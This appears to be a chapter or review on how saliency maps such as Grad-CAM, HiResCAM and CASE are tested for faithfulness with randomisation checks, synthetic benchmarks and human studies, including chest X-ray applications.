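If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they randomised the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, block by block from the logits down, and compared each new map with the original. In the second, they trained small networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared their maps with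 those of networks trained on the true labels.

Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens the enlarged Grad-CAM map by multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the result of guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient with respect to the pixels but discards negative values at every ReLU. It supplies the fine edges in Guided Grad-CAM, and it also failed on its own. Its maps barely changed as the weights became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

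By one measure, however, Grad-CAM did no better than the methods that failed. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two maps patch by patch, and on Inception v3 it placed Grad-CAM's maps among the least changed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that the measure itself is a problem. SSIM is the product of two factors. One compares the average brightness of two patches, and the other compares their patterns:

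$$\frac{k+2c}{k+v_1+v_2},$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the variances of the patches, $c$ is their covariance and $k$ is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, $c$ is zero. With the usual $k$ of 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1, this factor is then 0.009 for two noisy patches with variance 0.05, but 0.82 for two smooth patches with variance 0.0001. A method that produced pure noise would therefore pass with an almost perfect score. The formula may also explain Grad-CAM's result, because a small grid enlarged to the size of the image is smooth nearly everywhere.

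Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers as they were, and no new head can use what those layers ignore. For a head with pooling and one linear layer, one can work out what remains. If the class weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$, the CAM map is a random mixture of the same feature maps, and its average value after clipping is

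$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k A_k(x,y)^2}\,.$$

After randomisation, the map is still, on average, brightest where the channels are most active. Randomising a layer may barely affect networks with skip connections, which carry activations past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were clearly correlated, so the map should have stayed similar too.

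The choice of pictures also affects the test's result. A trained network should use the digit in a picture of a single digit on a black background, but a random network's map will probably highlight the digit as well, because there is nothing else to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each picture combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from a fixed group of classes determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this time, because its map for the trained network highlighted the espresso while its map for the random network covered both halves. Yona and Greenfeld tested no CAM methods and judged the maps by eye, but their examples show that failing the original test doesn't prove a method ignores the model.

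The type of network also affects the result. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tests four gradient-based methods, none of them a CAM method, on three detectors. All four did better on EfficientDet-D0 than on the two older detectors.

A method must pass this test to usefully explain a trained network, at least on tasks where the right map would change, but passing is far from sufficient. If someone turned every Grad-CAM map upside down, the maps for the trained and random networks would differ as much as before, so the method would still pass. The test can show that a map depends on the weights, but not that it highlights the right place. Grad-CAM passed even though it can highlight positions the head doesn't use, as it did in the network with a blind zone.

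### Two classes, one map

A map for "terrier" should differ from a map for "poodle" if it is meant to explain why the network chose one over the other. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested this on correctly classified images from samples of 1,000 per network. For each image, they made maps for the two most probable classes and measured the overlap between the maps' brightest 5% of pixels. They then tested whether the median overlap was below 50%, a lenient threshold, since two random selections of 5% would share only 5% of their pixels on average.

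The table gives the p-values for ImageNet. A value below 0.05 means the method passed, and a value near 1 means the overlap was typically above 50%.

| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, last normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
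| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet, and only at the last convolution. Williamson and colleagues attribute this to the layer having fewer than 20 active channels per class, all highly specific. But this convolution produces only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier, so its maps leave out most of the evidence. Grad-CAM failed at the normalisation layer, which contains all 1,920 channels.

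The p-values are also a poor measure of how large the overlap was. With hundreds of images, a median of 45% could produce a tiny p-value. The test compares little more than the peaks of the two maps, because 5% of the picture is about two and a half positions on a 7 × 7 grid.

A high overlap, which Williamson and colleagues treat as a failure of the method, can also be a correct description of the network. In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out that similar classes often have similar weights in the last linear layer. Their example is a photograph of a blue grosbeak, a bird that differs from the grandala mainly in the colour of its wings. The blue body raises the scores of both species, so the two Grad-CAM maps are almost identical.

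Suppose channel 1 responds to the blue body and channel 2 to the wing, each with an activation of 4 at its own position and 0 elsewhere. The weights on channels 1 and 2 are 3 and 1 for the grosbeak, and 3 and 0 for the grandala. Both raw maps are brightest at the body, and both account exactly for their logits. But the network scores the grosbeak higher only because of the wing.

| Map | Body | Wing |
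|---|---|---|
| CAM, grosbeak | 12 | 4 |
| CAM, grandala | 12 | 0 |
| Finer-CAM, grosbeak, γ = 0.6 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Finer-CAM, grosbeak, γ = 1 | 0 | 4 |
| CASE, grosbeak | 0 | 4 |
| CASE, grandala | 1.2 | −3.6 |

Finer-CAM replaces the logit $S_c$ with $S_c-\gamma S_d$, where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. With $\gamma=1$ this is the difference between two logits, which the probabilities determine. Zhang and colleagues use $\gamma=0.6$ by default and average over the three most similar classes. At 0.6, the body is still slightly brighter than the wing in the example. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, but with $\gamma=0.6$ it still shifts the output that the map explains by 40% of that number.

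The evaluation of Finer-CAM masked the brightest 5% of pixels and measured how much more probability the true class lost than its closest rival. On a dataset of 525 bird species, the difference was 0.174 for Grad-CAM and 0.192 for Finer-CAM. On CUB it was 0.101 and 0.112. The gains were small but appeared with all three CAM methods and all three datasets in the comparison. However, the score favours Finer-CAM because it rewards separating two classes, which is what the method aims to do. Comparing with only the second most probable class raised the score on the 525-species dataset to 0.198, while comparing with only the fourth brought no gain.

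CASE, the correction by Williamson and colleagues, lets the gradients determine how much to subtract. If $g_u$ is the gradient of the logit for class $u$ and $\bar g$ the mean gradient for the three classes most often confused with it, CASE uses

$$g_u^{\perp}=g_u-\frac{g_u\cdot\bar g}{\lVert\bar g\rVert^2}\,\bar g ,$$

which removes everything in $g_u$ that points in the direction of $\bar g$. (The original formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.)

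This nearly guarantees a good result in their own test. Take two classes $u$ and $v$, each with the other as its only comparison, and let $\theta$ be the angle between their gradients. Multiplying out the two corrected gradients gives

$$\cos\bigl(g_u^{\perp},g_v^{\perp}\bigr)=-\cos\theta .$$

The more similar the original gradients are, the more opposed the corrected ones become. In the example, the similarity between the two classes changes from 0.95 to −0.95. After clipping, one map shows only the wing and the other only the body, although the body raises both scores equally. With three comparison classes the relation is not exact, but the correction still makes similar classes less similar.

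The low overlap is therefore weak evidence that CASE describes the network better. In a masking test by Williamson and colleagues, the difference between CASE and Grad-CAM was not statistically significant on any of the four networks. On ResNet-50, hiding the brightest 5% of pixels lowered the class probability by 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM.

### Four pictures that cannot affect each other

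Neither kind of test described so far compares a map with a correct answer. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) introduced a test called DiFull, in which part of the correct answer is known. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, but passed each one through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own copy of the classification head. The score from the top left head can't depend on the other three photographs, so a correct map for that score gives them no attribution. The bottom right photograph shows the same class as the top left one, to catch methods that highlight a class wherever it appears.

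The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct quarter. It should be 1, and a uniform map would get 0.25. Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 attributions per method on VGG11 and ResNet18. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM all assigned attribution to both photographs of the repeated class, while LayerCAM did not. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), an extended version of the work, reports the same pattern.

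The cause is the single weight per channel, as in the blind-zone experiment. If a channel has the value 6 at one position in each of the two matching photographs, and the head uses only the first photograph, the map is equally bright at both positions and scores 0.5. LayerCAM and HiResCAM avoid this. Rao and colleagues tested the same calculation as HiResCAM, though not under that name, by multiplying gradient and activation at the last layer, and found almost perfect scores.

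Unlike the blind-zone network, DiFull needs no new training, because each head is a copy of the original one. The arrangement is still unusual, because in an ordinary classifier with global pooling, both photographs of the repeated class would contribute to the score, and a map that highlighted both would be right. Rao and colleagues also tried a milder version, in which the convolutional layers process the whole grid together and only the heads are separate, and got very similar results for CAM methods.

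DiFull can identify attributions that must be wrong, but within the correct quarter it can't tell a good map from a bad one.

### Birds with removable parts

A finer answer requires knowing which parts of an object matter. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated pictures of 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. A computer can redraw any bird without one of these parts. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing one doesn't produce an image unlike those the network was trained on, as covering it with a grey patch might.

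Two of their measures are especially useful here. The first adds up the map's values within each part, ranks the parts by these totals, and correlates the ranking with how much the logit falls when each part is missing. The published score runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for no relation, and the table below converts it back to an ordinary correlation. The second measure uses two other species, each of which shares two different parts with the bird in the picture. Each species' map should put more weight on the parts that species shares with the bird than the other species' map does. Guessing would be right half the time.

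| Network | Correlation, Grad-CAM | Correlation, Integrated Gradients | Right parts, Grad-CAM | Right parts, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 93% | 92% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 78% | 98% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 48% | 91% |

On the vision transformer, Grad-CAM was no better than guessing at finding the parts that belong to a class. On ResNet-50 it usually found them, but its ranking of their importance was almost unrelated to the effect of removing them.

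Grad-CAM did much better on VGG16 than on ResNet-50, even though it divides the logit exactly among positions with ResNet-50's usual head and not with VGG16's. The exact division applies only to positions, and this test measures parts of the picture. ResNet-50's last layer has a coarser grid than VGG16's, and its positions respond to larger windows, so a value at the beak may come partly from the eyes. Hesse and colleagues likewise suspect that coarse maps do badly because the parts are small. The network must also play a role, since Integrated Gradients, which attributes the score to pixels, had a lower correlation on ResNet-50 as well.

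The correct answer in this test is also a simplification, because removing one part at a time measures its importance only while all the others are present. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing one may hardly change the score, even though the network uses both. A map that gave each half the credit would then do badly on the test. Completeness and the strict form of sensitivity conflict in the same way.

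### Watermarks and markers

Planting a cue in the images makes it even easier to know what a map should highlight. Rattenberry's (2022) bachelor's thesis at Simon Fraser University, *Evaluation of Feature Attribution Methods in Interpretable Machine Learning*, used chest X-rays. Rattenberry added a watermark to some of them and changed the labels so that only these images were positive for COVID-19. A network could reach near-perfect accuracy only by using the watermark. Rattenberry trained a ResNet-34 and a VGG-16 on this data and compared Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM, Eigen-CAM and Full-Grad, Srinivas and Fleuret's method that also scores the biases.

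Full-Grad did best, especially after a threshold removed scattered faint values. The measure was intersection over union, which is higher for maps with a tight outline. Full-Grad includes gradients with respect to the pixels, so it can draw a small watermark sharply, which a map enlarged from a 7 × 7 grid can't do. Its lead may therefore be due more to resolution than to faithfulness.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook whose text an AI model wrote under Birchfield's direction, describes a similar experiment with an unexpected result. A small network was trained to distinguish cats from automobiles in CIFAR-10 photographs. A second network was trained on the same images, except that every automobile image had a white 5 × 5 pixel square in its top left corner. The second network classified 98% of the test images correctly when the square was added to them but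 only 63% without it, so it clearly relied on the square. The table shows how often the brightest point of each map was inside the 5 × 5 region.

| Network | Test images | Pixel gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | with the square | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square | with the square | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square | without the square | 56% | 92% |

The second row is good evidence that both methods can expose a shortcut when it is visible. In the third row, Grad-CAM's peak was in the corner for 92% of the images, although none contained a square. Birchfield argues that this favours Grad-CAM, because averaging the gradient smooths out noise and reveals what the network relies on internally.

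The score for an ordinary photograph could really depend on its corner. The book's standard network ends in global max pooling, which keeps each channel's largest value wherever it occurs. Such a network can recognise a corner only by the zeros that the convolutional layers add around the edge of the picture. A filter that has learned to detect a white square next to these zeros might also respond, more weakly, to the corner of a photograph without the square. If that response were the channel's largest value, it would contribute to the score, and the map would correctly highlight the corner.

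The pixel gradients give some reason for doubt, because they peaked in the corner for only 56% of the images. With max pooling, these gradients flow back only through the positions that supplied the largest values, so they directly measure which pixels would change the score. Grad-CAM spreads each channel's weight over the whole grid, including positions whose values the pooling discarded, so it could highlight a corner that had no effect.

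Blank maps are a more mundane possible explanation for the second network's result. If an image contains no evidence for "automobile", clipping may set the whole Grad-CAM map for that class to zero. Standard software then returns the first pixel, in the top left corner, as the maximum. Birchfield doesn't state which class score the maps explain or how the count treats blank maps. The first network's 0% shows that Grad-CAM doesn't favour this corner in every network, but some of the second network's maps could still be blank.

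The 92% therefore shows that the maps favour a location, not that they are faithful to the model. One could test the blank-map explanation by training another network with the square in the bottom right corner. If the peaks on clean images also moved there, the software's default could not be the cause. To test whether the network uses the empty corner, one could change the pixels there and see whether the score changes.

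### Which faults each test can catch

The tests differ most clearly in the kinds of bad map they would let through.

| Fault in the map | Random weights | Second class | Known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the edges in the picture, whatever the network | caught | caught | caught |
| Ignores the class, like EigenCAM | caught if only the head is random, because the map then stays the same; missed once lower layers are random too | caught | caught by DiFull and FunnyBirds |
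| Uses one weight for a whole channel | missed | missed | caught by DiFull |
| Is upside down | missed | missed | caught |
| Ranks regions correctly but gets the amounts wrong | missed | missed | missed |

The second-class test is the only one that a faithful map can fail on ordinary photographs in a correctly run experiment, because two logits may depend on the same evidence. A faithful map can also fail the randomisation test if the task or similarity measure is unsuitable.

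A single planted cue, like the watermark or the white square, is also unlikely to reveal the error that averaging causes. The channel that detects the cue is active mainly in one place, so multiplying the whole channel by one number still highlights that place. A test can expose the error only if the same pattern also appears somewhere the network can't use it. The repeated photograph in DiFull meets this condition, and a second watermark in a disconnected part of an X-ray would too.

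## Whether people can read and use the maps

A faithful heat map is of little use if people can't tell what it means. Kim and colleagues found only a clumsy way to describe a CAM value, in terms of feature values before pooling and softmax. For their own classifier, CALM, they describe the value more simply as the probability that the cue was at this position and that the network correctly predicted the true class.

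That sentence is easier to say, but it can mislead. Deleting a position with a positive CALM value can raise the probability of the class. The phrase "at this position" also suggests a small patch of the picture, although the value there can depend on the whole picture.

A class activation map can also be read directly if it has not been clipped or rescaled. When the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, each raw value divided by the number of positions is the amount that position adds to the logit. Subtracting the "cat" map from the "dog" map shows how each position affects the odds of "dog" against "cat". Deleting a position that contributes $v$ to the difference between the two logits divides those odds by $e^v$. In the toy network, the top left position contributes 2 and the odds are 2.7 to 1. Without that position they would be 0.37 to 1.

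It is less clear that users need such a reading. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested people on BagNet, a classifier with an even simpler rule. BagNet collects evidence from small regions of the image and predicts the class whose map has the highest total. Participants saw its maps of a bird for four classes and had to pick the class it had predicted. They were right 50.4% of the time when the network's prediction was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong, where guessing would give 25%. Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps, whose totals have no such simple meaning once rescaled, scored 69.2% and 53.6%. BagNet's precise rule clearly wasn't enough for people to read the totals by eye, though the comparison with Grad-CAM isn't clean because the two kinds of map came from different networks.

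A map's colours may matter more to its readers than its definition. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study by Famiglini and colleagues, who asked 16 medical professionals, including spine surgeons and radiologists, to look for fractures on X-rays using CAM maps. Traditional colour schemes were associated with higher diagnostic accuracy and more confidence.

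### Telling classes and networks apart

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with people for the original Grad-CAM paper. Both used Guided Grad-CAM, the sharpened version that later failed the randomisation tests, so they provide little evidence about the plain heat map.

One study used photographs that contained objects of exactly two classes. It showed 43 crowd workers a map for one of the classes and asked which class it depicted. Workers were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. If they could choose only between the two classes, guessing would give 50%, so even the better result is modest. In a study by Fu and colleagues, five people were right in 70.9% of cases with plain Grad-CAM.

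In the other study, which was about trust, Selvaraju and colleagues compared AlexNet with the more accurate VGG-16 on images that both networks had classified correctly. They showed 54 workers one map from each network and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2. The average score favoured VGG-16 by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

The second number should be read with caution, because guided backpropagation failed the same randomisation tests but its maps were still enough for people to prefer the better network. They may have preferred the sharper picture. Adding Grad-CAM raised the score by only 0.27. Because both networks classified every image correctly, the study couldn't show whether maps help people notice a mistake.

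### Spotting a wrong prediction

*HIVE* tested that directly. Each of its studies had 50 participants, recruited online. In one task, they saw a photograph of a bird with one prediction and its Grad-CAM map, but no species name, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet photographs, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

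Kim, Meister and colleagues call this confirmation bias. However, some participants may simply tend to say yes, and the study had no group that judged predictions without a map. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, because the study left out the species names so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew.

The main task avoids this problem, because participants had to choose the correct class from four maps. With Grad-CAM on birds, they chose correctly in 71.2% of cases when the network was right, but in only 26.4% when it was wrong, which is close to guessing. They could still identify the network's own choice in 53.6% of the wrong cases. People could therefore learn something from the maps about what the network favoured, which is the purpose of an explanation, but not whether the network was right.

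*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises *HIVE* for asking people to give fine-grained numerical ratings to vague concepts. The criticism is aimed at the part of *HIVE* that tests another kind of explanation, which compares parts of an image with training examples. It partly applies to the confidence ratings, but not to the task of choosing between four maps.

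People wanted explanations even though the explanations helped them little. Across all the methods in *HIVE*, participants would give up explanations only for a more accurate classifier, by an average of 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, included a group without maps. They showed 320 people an image, the label a ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence score, and asked whether the label was right. Most groups also saw a visual aid. A third of the images had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial images, in which tiny changes had fooled the network. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

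| Visual aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbation, a masking method | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Map of the most eye-catching object, made without the classifier | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three similar training images of the predicted class | 76.08 | 57.20 |

Grad-CAM made practically no difference. It also did not do significantly better than the map of the most eye-catching object, which contains no information about the classifier.

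Heat maps look more helpful if one counts only natural images and weights them by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. A simple rule that accepted every label above a confidence threshold was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw the confidence score were right 84.79% of the time, and people who also saw a heat map were right up to 88.77% of the time. People did about 6 to 8 points better than the simple rule with any of the three heat maps, including the one made without the classifier. The maps may help here by directing people's eyes to the object, which is useful but doesn't explain the network.

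A more faithful CAM method wouldn't have changed this result. Nguyen and colleagues took their Grad-CAM maps from the last layer of a ResNet, where averaging the gradient doesn't alter the map, so HiResCAM would have produced the same one. In a small follow-up with machine learning researchers, five people shown Grad-CAM maps were right 68.00% of the time, and six shown similar training images were right 76.67% of the time. The groups are too small for a firm conclusion, but the results don't suggest that the maps help experts more than similar images do.

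### The train and the tracks

Studies with people take effort, so researchers often measure how well the map covers the object instead. This is weak evidence of faithfulness. In an example from Draelos and Carin, a network recognises trains by the tracks, so a map that wrongly highlighted the train would score higher than a faithful one. Asking people how well a map fits the object has the same flaw, because they estimate the overlap by eye.

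Draelos and Carin ran such a study to compare how Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps look to people. For 250 pairs of an image and a class, they showed the two maps from the same network side by side, without naming the methods. For each pair, five crowd workers said which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the object. This gave 3,750 judgements from 42 workers.

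Workers mostly chose Grad-CAM, the less faithful method for this network. They judged its maps bigger more often than HiResCAM's for 16 of the 20 classes, smoother for all 20, and more focused on the object for 18. (The exceptions on focus were buses and potted plants.)

Grad-CAM also has better overlap scores overall for the same network, but the scores don't match the workers' judgements on some classes. For trains, workers found Grad-CAM more focused in 62% of judgements and HiResCAM in 16%, yet HiResCAM's overlap was 43.0% against Grad-CAM's 41.5%. The same reversal occurs for birds. The overlap scores cover many more images, so the two measurements aren't strictly comparable. Still, people may well mistake a large, smooth blob for a focused one.

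Overlap can be informative about the network if the map has been proved faithful, as it has for HiResCAM with a single linear layer. Draelos and Carin conclude from HiResCAM's low scores that their networks made some use of the background. That is possible, but a network that recognises a dog by its nose alone would also score low, because a small highlight lowers the score even when it is in the right place.

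Neither measure of overlap reliably predicts whether a map helps people. In *HIVE*, people's confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with how well the Grad-CAM map located the object. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of 0.15 to 0.22 between overlap and the accuracy of people's decisions. On dog breeds, they found practically none.

Medicine needs the same distinction, because doctors know where a disease should be visible. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) name the two properties separately in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. An explanation has "causal validity" if changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, and "causability" if it helps a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding. They stress that a model can satisfy one without the other.

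Applied papers often infer that a network learned relevant features because its maps highlight plausible regions. *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images* (2026) shows Grad-CAM maps for the eight cancer cases with the highest predicted probability. The maps are brightest over the central prostate and the pelvis, which the paper takes as evidence that the network learned relevant features and not artefacts. But an artefact can also lie over the prostate. If the cancer scans came from a machine with a different contrast, the network could detect that contrast there. These eight cases are also the least likely to reveal a problem, because the network classified them correctly and with high confidence.

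*Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (Dahes, 2025), a small study, makes a similar claim but also reports a counterexample. When the best network correctly detected a malignant tumour, the map highlighted the tumour, which Dahes takes as confirmation that the network focused on the disease. But the map also highlighted relevant areas when the network misclassified a malignant case as benign. Dahes warns that the map shows where a model concentrates but not why it makes its decision.

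### Chest X-rays

The most thorough evidence comes from chest X-rays, where radiologists have marked the abnormalities on many images. *AutoSIGHT* (2025) summarises a 2022 benchmark by Saporta and colleagues, in which Grad-CAM located abnormalities better than the six other methods, but all seven did poorly compared with human experts.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, confirm this with newer networks and also ask what the maps are useful for. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings from Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the radiologists' outline in 57.5% of cases for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer. Points that radiologists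 marked as most representative lay inside the outline in 88.8% of cases.

Individual results differ widely from the averages. The DenseNet's map found an enlarged heart in 96.4% of cases at the training hospital, but found thickening of the membrane around the lungs in 5.3% of cases in Hanoi.

The meaning of a miss depends on the network. The DenseNet ends in pooling and one linear layer, so its map peaks at the position that contributed most to the logit, although that position may have drawn on pixels elsewhere. A miss is therefore at least a hint that the DenseNet used something other than the marked abnormality. The transformer does not end this way, and its Grad-CAM maps agreed poorly with those of two other explanation methods, so a miss may just mean that the map is wrong.

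Heat maps are often supposed to warn a doctor that a particular prediction is wrong. To test this without knowing where the disease is, Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrates on the chest. Their score, enrichment, is the share of the map's total value that falls inside the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. If the chest covers half the image and contains 80% of the map's total value, the enrichment is 1.6. An evenly bright map scores 1.

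For the DenseNet, median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and false positive findings. The table shows how well enrichment separated the two. Each number is the probability that a random correct finding scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance level. The last column gives the same probability for the network's confidence, measured as the distance between the logit and the threshold for reporting a finding.

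| Test images | Enrichment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Confidence did better than enrichment at every site, though only slightly in Hanoi. To test whether combining the two would help, Chapagai and colleagues fitted a detector at the training hospital with and without enrichment. Adding enrichment never helped noticeably, and they could rule out a gain above 0.011 on the same scale for either network at any site.

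In Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered the score of the DenseNet's detector by 0.023. Maps that concentrated on the chest had been wrong slightly more often at the training hospital, so the detector learned to treat that concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, such maps were right more often. Much of this reversal probably came from a different mix of findings, but a hospital installing such a detector doesn't know its mix of errors in advance.

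The maps' failure here makes sense because they show where the evidence for the disease was, but not whether it was good. A false alarm needs strong evidence, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct alarm.

Enrichment is a crude measure of plausibility, because a map that highlights the wrong lung still counts as highlighting the chest. Chapagai and colleagues also ran no study with readers, and a radiologist who compares the bright spot with the tissue beneath it might notice problems that the score doesn't measure. However, they cite an earlier randomised study in which showing clinicians explanations did not make up for the harm that a systematically biased model did to their decisions.

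Some specialists don't regard explanations as essential. Innani and colleagues cite a consensus of 37 experts on AI-based biomarkers for cancer, who classed performance and generalisability as requirements but explainability only as recommended. Innani and colleagues think explanations aren't always necessary but contribute strongly to trust. The studies above suggest some caution about the last point, since people also trusted maps of wrong predictions.

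### Where coarse maps do help

Finding a shortcut requires less precision from a map. The user needs only a rough idea of whether the network relies on the animal or the snow, not exact values or a sharp outline.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 people. Participants saw images with a network's predictions, and most groups also saw heat maps. They then had to predict the network's answers for new images, without maps. This is a demanding test because people can pass it only by learning a rule that carries over to new cases. Each of the three rounds had five images to learn from and seven to predict. Each condition had roughly 30 participants.

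One network told huskies from wolves by the background, and it misclassified half of the images used in the study. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't easily tell apart. The last, a ResNet-50, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows the percentage of each network's answers that people predicted correctly, averaged over the three rounds.

| Task | No map | Map made without the network | Grad-CAM |
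|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6 | 58.6 | 82.5 |
| Leaves | 75.2 | 76.7 | 82.6 |
| Foxes | 59.9 | 56.1 | 53.7 |

On huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM did best of the six methods in the study, and the improvement was highly significant. The map made without the network didn't help, so the improvement didn't come just from people paying closer attention when given a colourful picture. This is the best evidence from human studies that Grad-CAM can reveal a shortcut. It agrees with the earlier results on planted cues and on the network that told doctors from nurses by their faces and hair.

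Grad-CAM's improvement on leaves was not statistically significant, although the improvements from three other methods with similar scores were. Each group had about 30 people, so that difference is weak evidence that Grad-CAM is less helpful than the other three. None of the methods helped on foxes.

Colin and colleagues computed deletion scores, a measure of faithfulness, for all six methods and found that the better-scoring ones were, if anything, less useful to people. Simplicity seemed to matter for one task, where the least detailed maps helped most. A coarse grid may even be an advantage when the question is whether a map highlights the animal or the background.

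Their explanation for the foxes is that a heat map shows which part of the image the network uses but not which feature of that part. If the map highlights the ears of both species, people still don't know whether the network responds to the ears' length, shape or colour. Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps helped less when the regions were more similar. Knowing where to look is enough with snow and grass, because anyone can see the difference.

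This also limits which shortcuts a map can reveal. It can reveal a watermark in the corner or snow behind a wolf because these are in a different place from the object. When the shortcut lies on the object, like a difference in contrast across a whole scan, the map looks reasonable.

People looking for shortcuts in a network can also use many images at once. One map that highlights a nurse's hair is weak evidence, since hair might matter in that picture for some harmless reason. If the same thing happens in many pictures, it suggests a hypothesis about the network that people can test without trusting the maps. Selvaraju and colleagues did this by changing the training pictures, but a doctor with one patient and one heat map has no such check.
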